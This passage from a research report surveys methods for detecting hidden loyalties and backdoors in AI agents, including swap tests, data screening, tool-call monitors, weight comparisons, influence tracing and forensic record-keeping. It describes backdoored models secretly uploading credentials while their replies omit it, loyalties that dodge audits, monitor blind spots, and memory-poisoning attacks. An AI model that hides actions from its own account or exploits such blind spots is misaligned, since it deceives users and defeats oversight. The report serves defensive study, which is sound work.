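If the agent bought Brand K, K is the obvious suspect, but the retailer and K's parent company also gained. A loyalty might also make the agent skip the page of the beneficiary's rival, and the sale could then go to a different brand each time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess is much easier than finding the right one. In several runs, their auditor had good evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion.

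The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, because the list of possible beneficiaries is short. It counts about 25 people worth checking first, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to the training systems. An auditor could then test the model for loyalty to each person on the list.

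Lamerton and Roger describe the same search but think brute force would cost too much, because the auditor has to test every possible beneficiary with every possible condition. At 20 conversations per combination, 25 beneficiaries and 20 conditions would take 10,000 conversations, which a developer could afford, but 2,000 beneficiaries would take 800,000. Their essay is also about people who want political power, whereas the beneficiary of a commercial loyalty could be any seller.

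A suspicious page makes the search much smaller. A page with ten brands and 15 features, such as badges and delivery terms, gives 150 pairs of one brand and one feature to test. The investigator could shuffle the features among the brands at random before each run, so that every run provides some evidence about many pairs. This design would suit a loyalty that depends on one badge and one brand, but it would probably miss one that depends on several features together.

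### Swapping the names

A swap test replaces one party's name with another's and keeps everything else the same. Lamerton and Roger used one to check that their 7B model was loyal to politician A in particular. They took the questions written for an auditor who knows everything, replaced A with each of four other politicians, and collected 50 answers for each name. The loyalty showed in 18% of answers about A and in 4% to 8% of answers about the substitutes.

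The substitutes probably scored above zero because a leading question can prompt a model to invent a loyalty. Without them for comparison, an auditor might take all of A's 18% as evidence of loyalty. But the difference between A and the closest substitute could be chance, since it is only nine answers against four, and the same model scored only 13.3% for A in the larger set of 150 answers.

Recreating the situation that sets off the loyalty gives a much clearer result. In the test conversations, the 7B model encouraged 69.5% of A's extreme supporters but none of the 100 extreme supporters of eight other politicians. The conversations differed in more than the name, so this was not a strict swap test. Still, it suggests that investigators should swap names in the situation, which here is the web page, rather than in questions about loyalty.

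*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a July 2026 hackathon entry, supports the same conclusion. When questioned, a small model supplied by the organisers denied having any loyalty. But when given identical business scenarios in which only the company's name changed, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The entry gives no rates and covers one model, so it adds only a little evidence.

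### Swapping brands on a page

The investigator would swap the names of Brand K and a rival, Brand J, on a results page and leave every price, rating and badge in place. If the agent keeps buying the same listing under its new name, it is following the product's features, but if it switches to the listing now labeled Brand K, it is following the brand.

That result shows favouritism towards K, but a model with no hidden loyalty could also favour K and produce it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran a swap test on four models with no known tampering. Each model ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a drop of 0.44 places. Even a less popular real brand, put on a page describing another company's product, ranked 0.19 places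 above the invented one.

The investigator has to remove the badge as well as swap the names to distinguish a preference for K from a loyalty that the badge triggers. The table gives invented purchase rates for one listing.

| | K, with badge | K, no badge | J, with badge | J, no badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a hidden loyalty to K | 80% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Agent that simply prefers K | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% |

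With the badge in place, swapping the names makes both agents look biased, by 50 points and 30 points. The informative quantity is how much more the badge does for K than for J:

$$I = \big[P(K, \text{badge}) - P(K, \text{none})\big] - \big[P(J, \text{badge}) - P(J, \text{none})\big]$$

The loyal agent has an $I$ of 60 − 15 = 45 points, while the agent that simply prefers K has an $I$ of 15 − 15 = 0. A large value can still come from an odd but innocent preference, so the investigator should also calculate $I$ for a reference model if one is available. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing each likely beneficiary against matched controls, and warns that a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a company.

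A strong ordinary preference can also hide a loyalty. Chu and Hou's models always chose the famous brand when the products were identical, so a badge could not have raised that brand's share. The investigator would need to make K's listing worse, for instance by raising its price, until the agent bought it about half the time without the badge.

An invented brand is a poor substitute for K because models rate unfamiliar brands lower. Among real brands, Monaco and colleagues found no clear difference between a more popular and a less popular substitute. A brand very similar to K best matches K's ordinary appeal, but if the attacker left out the contrasting examples, the loyalty may extend to that brand too and shrink the difference. Using several substitutes, some similar to K and some not, would guard against this.

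Replacing a brand's name may not conceal the brand. When Monaco and colleagues removed every name from a page and asked models whose page it was, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time. A loyal agent might recognise brand K's kettle from its description and buy it even under brand J's name. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the agent chose the kettle for its features.

### Screening the training data

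Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data than the finished model. They trained three more 7B models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary chats. For each mixture, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data, without telling it what to look for.

| Poison rate | Loyalty appeared when it should | Poisoned, among those rated 5 | Poisoned conversations to expect in 100 |
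|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 3 |

The screening model gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. At the lowest poison rate, a developer who screened 100 conversations would therefore have roughly a one in three chance of catching none, but one who screened 500 would almost certainly catch at least one. One is enough to reveal the poisoning, because there is no innocent reason for training data to show a model helping to plan political violence.

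Adding more clean training data hardly weakened the loyalty. But the researchers kept the number of times the model trained on a poisoned example at about 48,000, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker has fewer poisoned examples.

Screening would probably work much less well against a commercial loyalty, because poisoned purchases like those in the Adidas experiment look ordinary individually, while the poisoned conversations here were shocking. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warn that attackers may also pass on a trait through data that looks harmless, in which case reading examples would not help.

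Counting how often the agent buys each brand might reveal a hidden loyalty that reading the training examples would miss. Suppose the clean training data contains 200 pages on which Brand K's listing has a free-returns badge, and the agent buys K on 40 of them, or 20%. If an attacker adds 50 examples in which the agent sees the badge and buys K, the rate on such pages rises to 90 out of 250, or 36%, while the rate on pages without the badge stays the same. A rise that large would almost never occur by chance, even across the thousands of combinations of brand and badge that a developer might check. But it could also come from an honest supplier whose customers happened to like free returns on K's kettles.

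## Looking for tampering in weights, training records and incident logs

An investigator who can't identify the cause from an agent's choices can look for traces of tampering. Which traces they can check depends on their access. A company that rents an agent can record its tool calls. A company that has downloaded the model also has the weights, but normally only the developer has the training data. *SilentCall* tests detection methods that require different kinds of access on a single backdoor, in which an ordinary date triggers a hidden tool call.

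### A date that triggers a hidden upload

The researchers generated conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands, and made two copies of each. The system instructions gave a date before 2026 in one copy and a date in 2026 in the other. The 2026 copy also included an extra command that uploads the machine's stored credentials to an outside server. Nothing else differed, so the assistant's next reply was the same in both copies and did not mention the upload.

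They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 of these pairs. Both models then made the upload in at least 99.6% of test requests dated 2026, usually alongside the command the user had asked for. At the least random sampling setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. The original models, shown the same upload in their own record, mentioned it in over 90% of replies.

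Three checks caught the backdoor. The one that needs the least access is a monitor that reads each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call as safe, warning or critical, and passes the critical ones to a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. With the recommended language model as judge, the monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate calls. The classifier alone also caught every upload but wrongly flagged 16.35%. All the uploads used the same command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

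The next check requires the weights and involves raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The researchers set the temperature to 2.0 and gave the models requests with earlier dates, which should not trigger the upload. The tampered models still made the upload in 2% to 4% of runs, compared with at most 0.6% at temperature zero. Clean models trained on the same conversations, without the poisoned copies, never did so in 12,000 high-temperature runs.

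The most demanding check is an audit of the weights. The researchers measured how far training had moved each model's weights from the original Qwen weights, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{trained}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of weights in a given matrix that are no larger than $x$. They took the largest $D$ across all the matrices. It was 2.2 times as high for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as for its clean twin, and about 1.5 times as high for the larger one. To make this comparison, an auditor needs the original model and the recipe for training a clean twin.

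Standard benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones, because they average over ordinary requests, which the poisoned models handled normally.

### If the hidden action were a purchase

Nobody has tried these checks on a shopping agent with a hidden loyalty, so what follows is inference from how they work.

The monitor would probably approve the purchase, since it fits the user's request. The smallest judge the researchers tried missed two uploads for a related reason. In both cases the user had been asking about cloud storage credentials, so a command that handled credentials looked relevant. Buying a suitable kettle would look even more relevant.

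High-temperature sampling would lose most of its power to detect a backdoor that favours Brand K. It worked so well on the upload because clean models never make it, so 62 uploads in 3,000 runs were conclusive. Clean agents do sometimes buy Brand K. If a clean agent bought it 20% of the time on pages without the free-returns badge, and the loosened backdoor raised that to 23%, an investigator would need about 3,000 runs of each model for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a clean copy to establish the 20%, since raising the temperature changes a clean agent's choices too. And they would have to know which brand to count, just as the researchers had to know the upload's text to recognise it.

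The audit does not depend on what the backdoor does, so in principle it would work as well for a backdoor that affects purchases as for one that leaks information. But the poisoned copies made up half of the training data in this experiment. The Adidas backdoor took 50 examples among about 1,900, which would probably change the weights much less. A dishonest publisher could also misstate the training recipe, and the researchers did not test how closely the auditor's recipe has to match the real one.

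### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

An investigator who has a clean earlier copy of the model can subtract it from the suspect one and look at what changed. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this row by row. If $W_i$ is row $i$ of a weight matrix, the size of the change and its score are

$$d_i = \lVert W_i^{\text{suspect}} - W_i^{\text{clean}} \rVert, \qquad z_i = \frac{d_i - \bar{d}}{s_d}$$

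where $\bar{d}$ is the average change and $s_d$ is the standard deviation. A score above 3 marks a row that changed far more than the others.

Tanveer first tried to plant backdoors by editing the weights of 18 checkpoints (saved copies of models) from 14 architecture families. The clearest success was on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The edit took under six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, a few thousand numbers out of 2.8 billion. The edited model wrote a fixed marker word when it saw the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word matched the original model's at every position. That kind of behavioural check would have missed the backdoor, but the weight comparison gave a score of 226.

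High scores also came from models with no working backdoor, which weakens this evidence. The main comparison covered only six of the 18 checkpoints. Three of the six never produced the planted output in the test, yet they scored between 92 and 105. Two of the three that did produce it scored 42 and 28.

Poisoned training is harder to spot than a direct edit. Tanveer also compared a Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned data with one fine-tuned harmlessly by the same method. Their highest scores were 14.6 and 14.1, and fine-tuning had changed 196 matrices in each. The harmless run used half as many examples, so the two are not perfectly matched, but an investigator could not tell from either score alone which model it came from. The weight-based detector tested by Boisvert and colleagues flagged nearly every harmless task, so its alarms were similarly uninformative.

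Comparing weights is therefore most useful when the model should not have changed, or should have changed only in known places. Microsoft's edit of fewer than ten neurons would probably stand out against a clean copy. The comparison is much less useful for a shopping agent that the developer has legitimately fine-tuned on thousands of purchases. For that agent, the clean twin in *SilentCall* is a better reference than the original model because it has been through the same ordinary training.

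Tanveer built a scanner for investigators who don't have a clean copy of the model. It puts unusual words from the model's vocabulary into prompts and searches the output for requests to run programs, download files and so on. It gave each of 22 models one of three possible verdicts.

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tampered models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

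The strongest verdict was always right in this test, though Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models. The middle verdict is nearly useless as a warning because every clean model received it. Tanveer therefore claims that the scanner can support an investigation, not that it can certify a model as clean. The scanner would probably miss a loyalty to Brand K, because "free returns" is an ordinary phrase and a call to a checkout tool is not the kind of action it looks for.

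### When the trusted copy is also suspect

The comparison fails if the tampering happened before the two copies diverged. As a simplification, let $\theta_0$ be the weights that honest training would have produced, $b$ the change that the backdoor made, and $f$ the change from later fine-tuning. If the backdoor was already in the base model, subtracting the base from the finished agent gives

$$(\theta_0 + b + f) - (\theta_0 + b) = f$$

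and the backdoor drops out. The result contains only the fine-tuning, which may be entirely honest. The four-way comparison of behaviour with and without the badge fails for the same reason.

The developer may be able to go back further, to a checkpoint from before the suspect data entered the training, if it kept one and knows roughly when the data arrived. If the poison was in the web text from which the model first learned language, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, there may be no earlier checkpoint that can shop. A model from another company can serve as a rough reference for behaviour, but its individual weights do not correspond to those of the suspect model.

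A matching checksum or valid digital signature shows that a model file has not changed since it was published. If the publisher released a tampered model, both checks will still pass.

The investigator also has to test the exact file that the agent ran. People often compress open models to run on ordinary computers, and the SilentCall researchers point out that whoever does this can add a backdoor. Compression can also disable an existing backdoor. When Tanveer rounded the edited weights to 4-bit precision, none of the models produced the planted output in the tests. An investigator who downloads a different version from the one in use might clear a tampered agent or accuse the wrong publisher.

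### From a behaviour back to training examples

An investigator can try to identify which training examples caused the agent's behaviour. Ideally, they would remove one example, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour changes, then repeat this for every example. Retraining that many times would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate each example's effect.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of example $k$ on the behaviour $B$ in a test case $q$ as

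$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[ B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta) \right]$$

where $\theta$ are the model's actual weights and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ are the weights it would have had if training had treated example $k$ differently. One cheap estimate imagines a single extra training step on the example. That step moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla \ell_k$, where $\ell_k$ is the model's error on the example and $\eta$ is the step size, so the behaviour changes by about

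$$-\eta \, \nabla B \cdot \nabla \ell_k$$

A method called TracIn makes this calculation on several checkpoints from the training run and adds up the results.

The investigator has to choose what $B$ measures, and experiments by Li and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor that made it give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The training data also contained harmless examples in which the trigger appeared in other contexts and the answer was correct. The backdoor worked in 80.9% of cases. The researchers then used TracIn to rank the training examples, using four different measures of the behaviour.

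| What $B$ measured | Poisoned examples among the top tenth |
|---|---|
| The model's score for the wrong answer | 84% |
| That score's lead over the next-best answer | 75% |
| How well the model predicted the whole response | 50% |
| How well it predicted the explanation only | 11% |
| (Random choice, for comparison) | 11% |

When the researchers removed the top tenth of examples in the best of these rankings and retrained the model, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. That result is more convincing than the ranking because it shows what happens without those examples. An investigator who measured the explanation, however, would have found no more poison than by picking examples at random, and might have concluded that the data was clean. The choice of method also mattered, as three other gradient-based methods never got above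 24%, whichever measure the researchers used.

The random baseline implies that about a tenth of the data was poisoned, so the best ranking found roughly four-fifths of the poisoned data. A shopping backdoor might involve a much smaller share, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work in that case.

For a shopping agent, an obvious choice of $B$ is the agent's probability of buying Brand K. But that would turn up every honest purchase of Brand K in the training data. A better measure might be how much the badge raises the probability:

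$$B = \log P(\text{K} \mid \text{badge}) - \log P(\text{K} \mid \text{no badge})$$

Nobody has tested this method. It would work only once the investigator suspects both the brand and the badge, so behavioural tests would have to come first. But unlike reading through the training data, it does not require the poisoned examples to look bad.

### Matching a bad output to bad data

Many developers do not keep the checkpoints or gradients that these estimates need. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does not need them. It starts from a user's report that a programming assistant has suggested unsafe code. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 most similar files from the training data, and a language model checks whether each contains the same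 unsafe behaviour.

Most tests used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. After the researchers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace took under a minute and cost about 33 cents.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 0.05% of the clean files, or 40 of 80,000. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A person could check a list that short, but it would be a poor basis for accusing everyone who had contributed a file on it.

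Gao and colleagues leave agents to future work, and the method would not transfer easily to a shopping agent. It can match an assistant's unsafe code suggestion to the training file because the code is recognisably unsafe in both, whereas a purchase of Brand K looks ordinary. A search for similar examples would return every customer purchase of a Brand K kettle, and the language model would flag none of them.

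CodeTracer also assumes that the base model is clean and that users report incidents honestly. The second assumption is risky when companies compete. A rival of Brand K could fabricate a few suspicious purchases to lead the investigation to the honest Brand K examples in the training data. The researchers suggest having a person screen the reports.

Neither method identifies who tampered with the data. If most of the influential examples came from one supplier, investigators have a lead, but the supplier might have collected them from a contaminated website. Ordinary training logs won't help much either. In the SilentCall experiments, four runs with the same mix of data ended with almost identical training error, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

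### One incident and three investigators

In a real case, different organisations would hold different parts of this evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a procedure for such investigations and illustrates it with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant reads from a document store, looks at customers' histories and can carry out transactions. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

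At the start of an investigation, the cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions. The model's provider has full access, the firm has partial access, and a regulator has only outside access.

| | Provider | Firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence it holds | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Prompts, logs, stored documents, customer histories, tool calls, records of the transaction checks | The assistant's outputs, the reported version name, and whatever the others hand over |
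| What it finds | The steering goes back to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured | The harmful pattern is real, but either the model or its input could be responsible |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The findings are invented for the story, so the confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgement. "High" seems generous for the provider. Li and colleagues showed that tracing can succeed or fail completely depending on what the investigator measures, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe such techniques as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider's case would be much stronger if it retrained the model without the suspect examples and the steering stopped.

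The interpretation of the firm's finding depends on which model it tested. If it gave the document to the deployed model and nothing happened, the document is probably not enough to cause the steering. If it used a different model, the document could still be harmless text that triggers a backdoor in the deployed one.

The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it has the best evidence about whether its own training was at fault and would benefit if everyone blamed the document. The regulator has no such conflict but has to ask the provider for the evidence, and there is no standard procedure for disclosing it.

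Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory disappear first, within a request or between requests. The full text that the model read is lost next, unless someone logged it. Logs, document stores and the agent's memory last longer, although the document stores and the agent's memory keep changing. The weights and training data last longest, but the people who first notice the harm usually can't access them.

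In the invented case, the provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so the regulator can't examine the version that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that providers issue a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model version, settings and stored documents behind it. No such system is in general use. They say the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not define this way of proving which version was used. An ordinary shopping agent might not count as high-risk.

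### Poisoned memory

The advice firm would also have to consider the assistant's memory. Many agents save notes about their users and past tasks, then retrieve the relevant ones later. Text saved there, like the prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, can keep influencing the agent without changing its weights. Matsuoka describes this as a two-stage attack, in which one text plants a rule in the memory and another, possibly innocent, text later causes the agent to retrieve it.

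Suppose an agent's memory contains the note "this customer had a good experience with Brand K's free returns". When a page mentions free returns, the agent retrieves the note and buys from Brand K. On other pages it shops normally. This behavior looks exactly like a backdoor with a free-returns trigger, and a removal test on the page would give the same result for both. In experiments that Matsuoka reviews, three false records disguised as technical facts, incident reports or company policies misdirected agents in up to 85.9% of cases. Another attack succeeded over 80% of the time on average, with false records making up less than 0.1% of the memory store.

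The investigator can tell the two apart by changing the memory and the model one at a time while keeping the page and request the same. The table shows how often each agent would be expected to buy Brand K.

| Cause | Suspect model, saved memory | Suspect model, empty memory | Reference model, saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the weights | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Poisoned memory | Often | Rarely | Often |
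| Text on the page | Often | Often | Often |
| Weights and memory together | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

As in the four-way comparison, the reference model has to behave like an untampered copy of the suspect model. The first row covers accidental preferences as well as implanted loyalties. The case in the last row is possible because, as Matsuoka notes, a weak tendency in the weights may need something in the memory to complete it.

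An investigator could easily reach the wrong conclusion by comparing the suspect agent with a freshly installed reference model. The reference model would have no memory, so it would not buy Brand K, and the investigator would blame the suspect's weights for a purchase caused by a note in the suspect's memory.

The repair also depends on where the tampering is, since replacing the model leaves a poisoned memory in place and clearing the memory leaves a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding the memory from records whose origin is known, and restoring startup instructions and add-ons separately. Attackers already use such places to keep malware running. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages wrote commands into the settings of coding agents and text editors, so that it ran again whenever a developer opened a session or folder. The malware did not create a preference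 in the agents, but an investigator who looked only at the model would have missed it.

### What the deployer has to save

Most of these comparisons are impossible if the company running the agent kept only its purchases and its final messages. For each run it needs:

- everything the model read at each step, including the system instructions, the tool descriptions and each page as the agent received it, because the shop may change the page the next day;
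- every tool call and result, including the listings that the agent passed over;
- the contents of the memory at the time, with a record of when each note arrived and where it came from;
- the exact model version, plus the temperature and other settings, and for a downloaded model a copy of the file itself.

Besides records of individual runs, the company needs a copy of the model from before each update or round of fine-tuning, to use as a reference. It also needs the fine-tuning data, including who supplied each example, along with the training settings and some intermediate checkpoints. If the company adds timestamps and checksums when it saves these records, it can show later that nobody has altered them.

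These records would contain a lot of personal information, since the agent reads customers' requests, addresses and purchase histories. A company could reasonably keep full records for a limited period and keep them longer if someone reports a problem. But it may take months of purchases to notice a hidden loyalty, and by then the early records would be gone.

A company that rents its model can save the run records but not the weights or the training data. It can at most require the provider by contract to keep old model versions and training records, and to give an independent investigator access to them after an incident.
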